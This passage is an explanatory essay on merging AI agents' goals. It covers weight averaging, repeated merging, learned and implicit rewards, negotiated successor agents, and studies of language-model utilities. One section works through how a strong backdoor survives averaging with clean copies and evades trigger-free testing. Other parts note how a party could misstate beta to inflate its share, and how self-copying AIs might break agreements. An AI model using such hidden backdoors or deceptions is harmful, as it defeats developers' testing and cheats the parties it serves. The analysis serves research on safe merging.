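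The quadratic example with the best point at (0.1, 0.9) shows the effect of drifting. The results below use a step size of 0.01 and enough rounds for the merged network to settle.

| Steps between merges | Merged network settles at | Each party's loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.10, 0.90) | 0.90 |
| 10 | (0.17, 0.83) | 0.96 |
| 50 | (0.39, 0.61) | 1.73 |
| Until each copy is fully trained | (0.50, 0.50) | 2.50 |

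After each merge, training moves the first weight quickly back towards 0 in A's copy, because A's reward is steep in that direction, but only slowly towards 1 in B's copy. This difference in speed reflects how much each party cares, and frequent merging preserves it in the average. If training continues until both copies reach their preferred values, the average no longer reflects how much each party cares.

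Shorter intervals work better in this example, but Ghari and colleagues found that an intermediate interval worked best. They compared the methods on three tasks: designing small molecules, designing DNA sequences that are active in particular cells, and summarising Reddit posts. Each task had three equally important rewards.

| Average score | Combined reward | Soup | Repeated merging |
|---|---|---|---|
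| Molecules (merging every 4 of 100 steps) | 1.291 | 1.306 | 1.402 |
| DNA (every 8 of 200 steps) | 0.567 | 0.567 | 0.593 |
| Summaries (every 40 of 160 steps) | 0.453 | 0.473 | 0.485 |

The ordinary soup again matches or slightly beats training on a combined reward. Ghari and colleagues suggest that a combined reward can keep a model from learning skills specific to one goal, which might explain why it helps to let the copies specialise for a while. But their implementation of the combined reward differs from the formula that corresponds to merging at every step, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the interval between merges. For molecules and DNA, they also averaged only over the outputs that no other output of the same model beat on every reward. These averages are useful to a chemist who wants a few excellent candidates, but they are less informative about how an agent usually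 behaves.

On molecules, repeated merging had the highest average reward, but its rewards were less consistent across the three goals than the soup's. It scored slightly lower than the soup on the gap between two of the molecule's energy levels and higher on the other two properties.

Ghari and colleagues also prove that repeated merging approaches the joint optimum over training if the losses are convex (bowl-shaped) in the weights. The losses of real networks are not convex. The guarantee is weaker when each party does much better at its own optimum than at the joint one, so it is weakest for parties with strongly conflicting goals.

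### Goals that conflict strongly

Most tests of soups use rewards that partly agree. A summary can be both complete and accurate, and two measures of beauty will give many of the same pictures high scores. Rame and colleagues acknowledge that soups would probably do worse with fully opposed rewards, for two reasons. Networks trained on opposed rewards should end up further apart, where the linear approximation is worse, and their rewards should depend on the weights in more different ways, which raises the upper bound on the shortfall. In the image experiment, the soups did worse when the researchers added a third reward that tended to be high for poor-quality images.

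Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Preference Optimization*, report a sharper conflict among helpfulness, humour and harmlessness. They trained a separate version of Zephyr, a language model with 7 billion parameters, for each goal, and each version scored below zero on the other two. A fair lottery among those versions would give average rewards of −0.28 for helpfulness, −0.27 for humour and −0.07 for harmlessness. The paper's own method trains one model to do as well as possible on a main goal while keeping its scores on the others above a minimum. That model scored 0.39, 0.22 and 0.17 respectively.

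Joint training evidently found responses that served all three goals moderately well, although none of the specialists favoured them. This repeats the door example in a real language model. The comparison did not include a soup, but with these numbers a soup could satisfy the lottery condition and still have a negative reward for every goal.

Comparisons with other methods don't settle how good soups are. *Rewards-in-Context* trains a single model on examples labelled with their rewards, and Agnihotri and colleagues describe it as better than soups. In Ghari and colleagues' experiments, it did better than soups on DNA but worse on molecules and summaries. They attribute its poor result on molecules to a mismatch between the pre-training data and the labelled examples.

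Shi and colleagues also tried negative priorities for safety. At −2 or lower, multi-objective decoding still produced coherent text, but the soup did not, and in one case it repeated a single word. Two copies can be close enough that every blend between them works, even though a point two or three times as far out is beyond the range where the network is nearly linear.

### A safe model and a harmful one

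The most extreme conflict is between a safe model and one trained to cause harm. The harmful behaviour may be general, or it may be a *backdoor*, which stays hidden until the input contains a particular trigger. The near-linear approximation predicts that as the harmful model's share of the average decreases, the harm will decrease more abruptly than it would if it were proportional to that share.

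Suppose a starting model scores a harmful response 4 points below an ordinary one, so it gives the harmful response about 2% of the time. A backdoored copy raises the harmful response's score by some number of points when the trigger is present. Clean copies are unchanged from the starting model, and all copies count equally in the average.

| Points added by the backdoor | Backdoored copy alone | Averaged with one clean copy | Averaged with three clean copies |
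|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 88% | 27% | 8% |
| 16 | over 99.9% | 98% | 50% |

Each percentage is the chance of the harmful response when the trigger appears. Averaging reduces the points in proportion, but that chance does not fall in the same proportion. Although the two backdoored copies behave much alike before merging, one merge mostly removes the weaker backdoor and leaves the stronger one almost intact.

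The figures change if the backdoor uses neurons that the clean copies don't. With two layers of weights, as in Shi and colleagues' proof, averaging with one clean copy cuts the added points to a quarter instead of a half. The strong backdoor then has a 50% chance of producing the harmful response, compared with 98% in the linear estimate. So even the direction of the result can depend on how the network stores the behaviour, which an engineer can't tell by watching the behaviour itself.

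The same arithmetic applies to a model that is harmful without any trigger. Further safety training of the clean copy can help by lowering its score for the harmful response. If that copy scored the harmful response 12 points below the ordinary response, it would cancel a copy that scored it 12 points above, and the merged model would be equally likely to give either response. Neither a party that wants the harmful response nor one that wants to prevent it would do better than under a lottery between the two responses.

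These predictions come from a simple approximation, and trained networks may behave differently, so a developer would need to test the merged model itself. Tests without the trigger would not detect a backdoor, because the copies and their average all behave normally on those inputs.

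## What adding the goals would require of neural agents

To add two agents' goals, someone has to find out how much each agent values every outcome, put those values on one scale, and train an agent on the total. Commenters on Dai's 2019 post about how easily AIs might coordinate argued about whether neural-network AIs could do this.

### Isolating the utility function

One reader objected that AIs may not have explicit utility functions. Even an AI that behaves like a utility maximiser might encode its utility inside a neural network, in a form that is hard to write down. Dai replied that the AIs would only need to isolate the parts of their networks that encode utility, without writing it down, and could then optimise a weighted average of those parts' outputs. He added that they would probably also have to look inside the networks to settle the priorities.

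Dai is right that a utility function doesn't have to be written as a formula. A network that takes a description of an outcome and returns a score can serve as one, even if nobody understands how it works. But it has to score outcomes. The action values that many agents learn can't be used instead, because they are learned on the assumption that the agent will go on to pursue its own goal alone. That assumption made the averaged action values too high in the passage with two rooms.

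A network may also have no such part to isolate. Agent A can go left in every run without storing the 0.8 for the door anywhere in its weights.

Even when both networks have such a part, the two parts may need different inputs. If A's part works on A's internal summary of a scene, the merged agent must also include A's perception. That perception may misread scenes that B's plans regularly produce but that were absent from A's training.

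Dai considered the possibility that an AI's utility function is too entangled with the rest of the network to separate. He saw no reason why AIs with cleanly separable utility functions shouldn't be nearly as intelligent, and he expected them to outcompete the entangled ones because they could merge. His prediction holds only if a separable design reduces capability only slightly and merging brings large benefits, and there is not yet much evidence on either.

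In a keynote at a workshop in San Diego in December 2025, Beren Millidge suggested that AIs might merge instead of trading, and let their "joint utility functions" act in the world. He credited the researcher Andrew Critch with the idea of combining utility functions in shares that add up to 1. He also listed merging weights and running several models side by side as an ensemble among the things AIs can do and humans can't, but he didn't discuss how differently the results would behave.

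### Learning a reward model for each party

If nobody can extract a party's utility from its network, an engineer can try to estimate it from the party's choices. LEMUR, the method that Adikari and colleagues tested on the simulated cheetah, does this for two or more teachers. It needs teachers that can compare two pieces of behaviour, and an environment in which to practise. It then works as follows:

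- An exploring agent tries out varied movements and stores what happens.
- Each teacher compares pairs of 50-step clips from this store, and a separate reward model for each teacher learns to predict the answers.
- Six policies train on different weighted sums of the learned rewards and share their experience.
- At intervals, the teachers answer more questions, the reward models learn from the answers, and the program recalculates the reward for all the stored experience.

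The reward models use a standard formula, the *Bradley-Terry model*. If a teacher's total rewards for two clips are $U_1$ and $U_2$, the probability that it prefers the first clip is

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(U_1-U_2)}}.$$

LEMUR's welfare score counts the worse-off teacher more heavily. The only other method in that comparison, PbMORL, pools all the answers in a single reward model, as if they came from one teacher. On the cheetah, LEMUR scored 4,886 and PbMORL scored 3,313. The standard deviations over five runs were 412 and 929, so the difference is fairly clear.

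LEMUR also worked when the teachers' priorities conflicted more strongly. When one teacher gave 90% priority to speed and the other gave 90% to saving effort, each got a return within 10% of what it got when the policies were trained on the true rewards. But each teacher could pick the policy it preferred from the set, so this test doesn't measure how well any single policy served both.

A single agent trained on the plain average of the two learned rewards made almost no progress. Adikari and colleagues conclude that collapsing conflicting rewards into one number harms performance, which seems to count against adding goals at all. But the agent more likely failed because it had no other policies to share experience with. Removing the shared experience reduced LEMUR's performance more than removing the early exploration or the recalculated rewards. The averaging is an unlikely cause because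 the average of the two teachers' goals lies between two goals that the policies learned well. In another test, all six policies trained on one welfare score computed from both rewards, and did about as well as policies trained on different sums.

Each teacher answered 3,900 questions by default, though 260 were enough to produce adequate policies. The researchers also took the teachers' place, answering 200 questions each in under half an hour.

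This approach is limited because a reward model is reliable only for behaviour similar to what the teachers have judged. LEMUR takes all its clips from the initial exploration, so the teachers never judge behaviour that the policies discover later. The task was also easier in the main experiments because the program was given each scripted teacher's relative priorities for speed and effort. Without this information, LEMUR still found compromises, but with somewhat lower returns.

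To merge two AIs in this way, an engineer would put the AIs in the teachers' place. A robot policy that only outputs motor commands can't compare clips, so the method can be used only with agents that can answer questions or express preferences in some other way.

### Reading the reward from the policy

If a model was trained to the optimum with a KL penalty, an engineer can work out its reward from its probabilities without asking it questions. The reward for any response is $\beta$ times the logarithm of the ratio between the model's probability and the reference policy's, plus a constant. An engineer who has both parties' models, the reference policy and the two values of $\beta$ can calculate this *implicit reward* for each model, weight the two results by the agreed shares, and train a new agent on the sum.

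For agent A in the corridor, with $\beta = 0.1$ and a reference that chooses evenly, the calculation goes like this:

| | Left | Right | Door |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's probability | 0.881 | 0.00004 | 0.119 |
| Reference probability | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Implicit reward, without the constant | 0.10 | −0.90 | −0.10 |
| A's actual utility | 1 | 0 | 0.8 |

Every implicit reward is 0.90 below the true utility, and shifting all options by the same amount changes no choices. Averaging A's implicit rewards with B's gives −0.40 for each end and −0.10 for the door, so the door leads by 0.3, as it does with the true utilities.

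The product policy uses the same information, but training a new agent has two advantages. First, the engineer can choose a smaller penalty than the original developers did, which brings the new agent closer to using the door every time. Second, the implicit reward applies to a whole response, so training on it avoids the errors from multiplying probabilities one token at a time.

This method works only for models trained in that way. An engineer can calculate the ratio for any two language models that give probabilities for the same text, but the result need not be a reward. If a developer trained a model only to imitate legal documents, the ratio would mostly measure how closely a sentence resembles legal writing.

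Even for suitable models, the calculation depends on very small probabilities. With $\beta = 0.1$, a tenfold error in the probability of one option changes its implicit reward by 0.23, more than the 0.2 difference between A's utilities for the left end and the door. The method fails altogether if A goes left in every run.

### Building a successor by negotiation

In 2023, Dai responded to the argument that AIs look increasingly unlikely to have explicit utility functions, so merging their utility functions would be no more realistic than merging those of humans. He thought that AIs that improve themselves would probably end up with a utility function or some other stable record of their values, because it would guard against value drift and manipulation, and would make coordination easier. But he also argued that AIs without one could negotiate and build a successor together, with values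 that are a compromise between their own. He expected this to be much easier for AIs, and to take far fewer resources, than the nearest human equivalent, which he tentatively suggested was having and raising children together.

This route needs two agents that can judge proposals, and a reliable way to build an agent with the values they agree on. In the corridor, A and B would each only have to compare the door with a fair coin toss between the two ends, without stating any utilities. Both prefer the door, so they can agree to build a successor that uses it. They don't need a common scale, because each judges the options only for itself.

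A successor that acts in the wider world will soon meet situations that A and B did not discuss, and they need to know beforehand what it will do in them. They could agree on a general rule for trading off their goals, but then they would again have to write down something like a utility function. Otherwise they have to trust the successor to extend their agreement in a way they would both accept. Dai thought that AIs with simple values, such as paperclip maximisers, would have an advantage here, and he considered this bad news.

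In an experiment reported in *Utility Engineering*, researchers collected preferences from a simulated assembly of citizens, with profiles based on US census data, and altered a language model's preferences to match the assembly's. The model's political bias decreased, and the change carried over to scenarios outside the training data. The experiment did not cover bargaining, since none of the simulated citizens could refuse a deal or hold out for better terms.

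### Scale, errors, cost and checking

Learned rewards do not supply a common scale. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the size of a party's utilities depends on how consistently it answers. Suppose A prefers its own end to the door in 88% of comparisons, and B prefers its own end to the door in only 55%. The fitted difference in utility is then 2 for A and 0.2 for B. If the rest of their answers follow the same pattern, A's utilities are ten times as large as B's, so with equal priorities the merged agent goes left instead of using the door. B gets nothing because it answered less consistently, which may have little to do with how much it cares. LEMUR's experiments avoid this problem because both teachers value the same two quantities in the same units.

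Errors in learned rewards do more harm when an agent optimises those rewards. Suppose the corridor has 1,000 more options, each worth 0.5 to both parties, and every learned utility has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.2. Averaging the two parties' utilities reduces the standard deviation to about 0.14. But the highest-scoring of the 1,000 options will typically score about 0.96 because of its errors, so the merged agent will usually choose it over the door, which is really worth 0.8. A single large error in either party's reward model can therefore deprive both parties of the compromise.

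Adikari and colleagues saw signs of this with a method that learns its rewards once and then leaves them fixed. On a simulated hopping robot, the method's true returns rose until about the middle of training and then steadily fell, as happens when a policy moves beyond the data its reward model learned from. LEMUR's own reward models varied in accuracy. The correlation between their rankings of individual moments and the true rankings was 0.95 for the hopping robot, 0.71 for the cheetah and 0.52 for an arm that closes a drawer. Training the merged agent with a KL penalty would limit the damage from errors in the reward models, but would also make it harder to reach a compromise that the reference policy rarely uses.

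All three routes end with training a new agent, and averaging is appealing largely because it avoids that training. LEMUR trains two reward models and six policies. An engineer can compute implicit rewards without asking any questions, but has to run every training response through both parties' models and the reference model.

Each party also has to check that the new agent will serve its goals. Part of this is easy with learned rewards, because A can test its own reward model on new comparisons and inspect the code that adds the rewards. Implicit rewards leave more room for cheating. If B's model was trained with $\beta = 0.1$ but B claims it was 0.5, B's rewards count five times as much as they should, and A can't detect this from the model alone.

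Checking the finished agent is harder, because training on the agreed reward does not guarantee that the network will pursue it in every situation. To be 95% confident that an agent fails in fewer than one run in 1,000, the parties would need about 3,000 test runs without a failure, and even those would not rule out a backdoor.

Millidge suggested that AIs could monitor each other by reading source code and embeddings (the lists of numbers with which a network represents its inputs), perhaps well enough to make deception essentially impossible. To do this, they would have to recognise a goal in those numbers, which is much the same problem as isolating a utility function. The reader who disagreed with Dai in 2019 was also less optimistic about enforcement, because a program that can copy itself anywhere may be able to break an agreement easily.

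### Do language models have utilities to add?

Harsanyi's theorem assumes that each founder's choices fit a utility function. *Utility Engineering* gives the main evidence that language models' choices come close to fitting one. The researchers asked 23 models to choose between pairs drawn from 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. The largest models had circular preferences (X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X) in fewer than 1% of sampled triples. Larger models also rated lotteries closer to the average value of their prizes, the property that a weighted sum of utilities needs.

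The researchers also trained a linear formula to predict a model's utilities from its internal numbers. In larger models, the formula predicted choices almost as well as utilities fitted directly to those choices. This offers some support for Dai's idea that AIs could isolate their utilities, but the formula may rely on numbers that play no part in making the choices. When the models answered open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest ones named their highest-rated option just over 60% of the time.

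Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested whether these preferences hold up when the questions change. They wrote three weaker and three stronger versions of 100 of the outcomes, then compared all seven versions of each with 30 other statements. A model with coherent values should never choose a stronger version less often than a weaker one. GPT-5.4 met this standard in 41.3% of cases when it answered immediately and in 58.6% when it reasoned first. A smaller model in the same family did better, with 54.1% and 74.3%, so coherence did not simply increase with size. The test is strict, because one small dip among the seven results counts as a failure. Seven different results in random order would pass only about once in 5,000 tries, so the models' preferences clearly have some order. But an optimiser that relied on them would sometimes choose a worse version of an outcome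 over a better one.

Adding utilities requires knowing how strongly each agent prefers one outcome to another, as well as how it ranks them, and the strengths look less stable than the rankings. *Utility Engineering* reported that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. When someone reran part of the study with a question that explicitly said the people not saved would die, the preferences between nationalities and religions became much weaker.

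Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, tested the sizes of preferences by asking six models how much a described person would pay for flights, apartments and hotel rooms. If the person would pay $300 for one flight and $250 for another, and both cost the same, then making the second flight $50 cheaper should leave the person indifferent. When the researchers asked the models for that price difference directly, the answers often disagreed with the separate valuations, even when they asked more times. The models were judging somebody else's preferences, so the results bear most directly on plans to have a language model estimate a party's utilities.

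*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* tested whether the preferences affect what models do. Seven models wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for imaginary competitions in which a sponsor would fund some outcome if the entry won. Other models judged the entries without knowing which outcome was on offer. Entries for outcomes the writer had ranked high beat entries for outcomes it had ranked low 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. Telling the models to try hard produced the better entry 76.8% of the time, so they had room to improve.

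A merged agent has to choose the outcomes it prefers, but it doesn't have to work harder for them. However, if a model's rankings have little influence on its behavior outside the questionnaire, an agent trained on the sum of two such rankings could pursue goals that neither original agent pursued.
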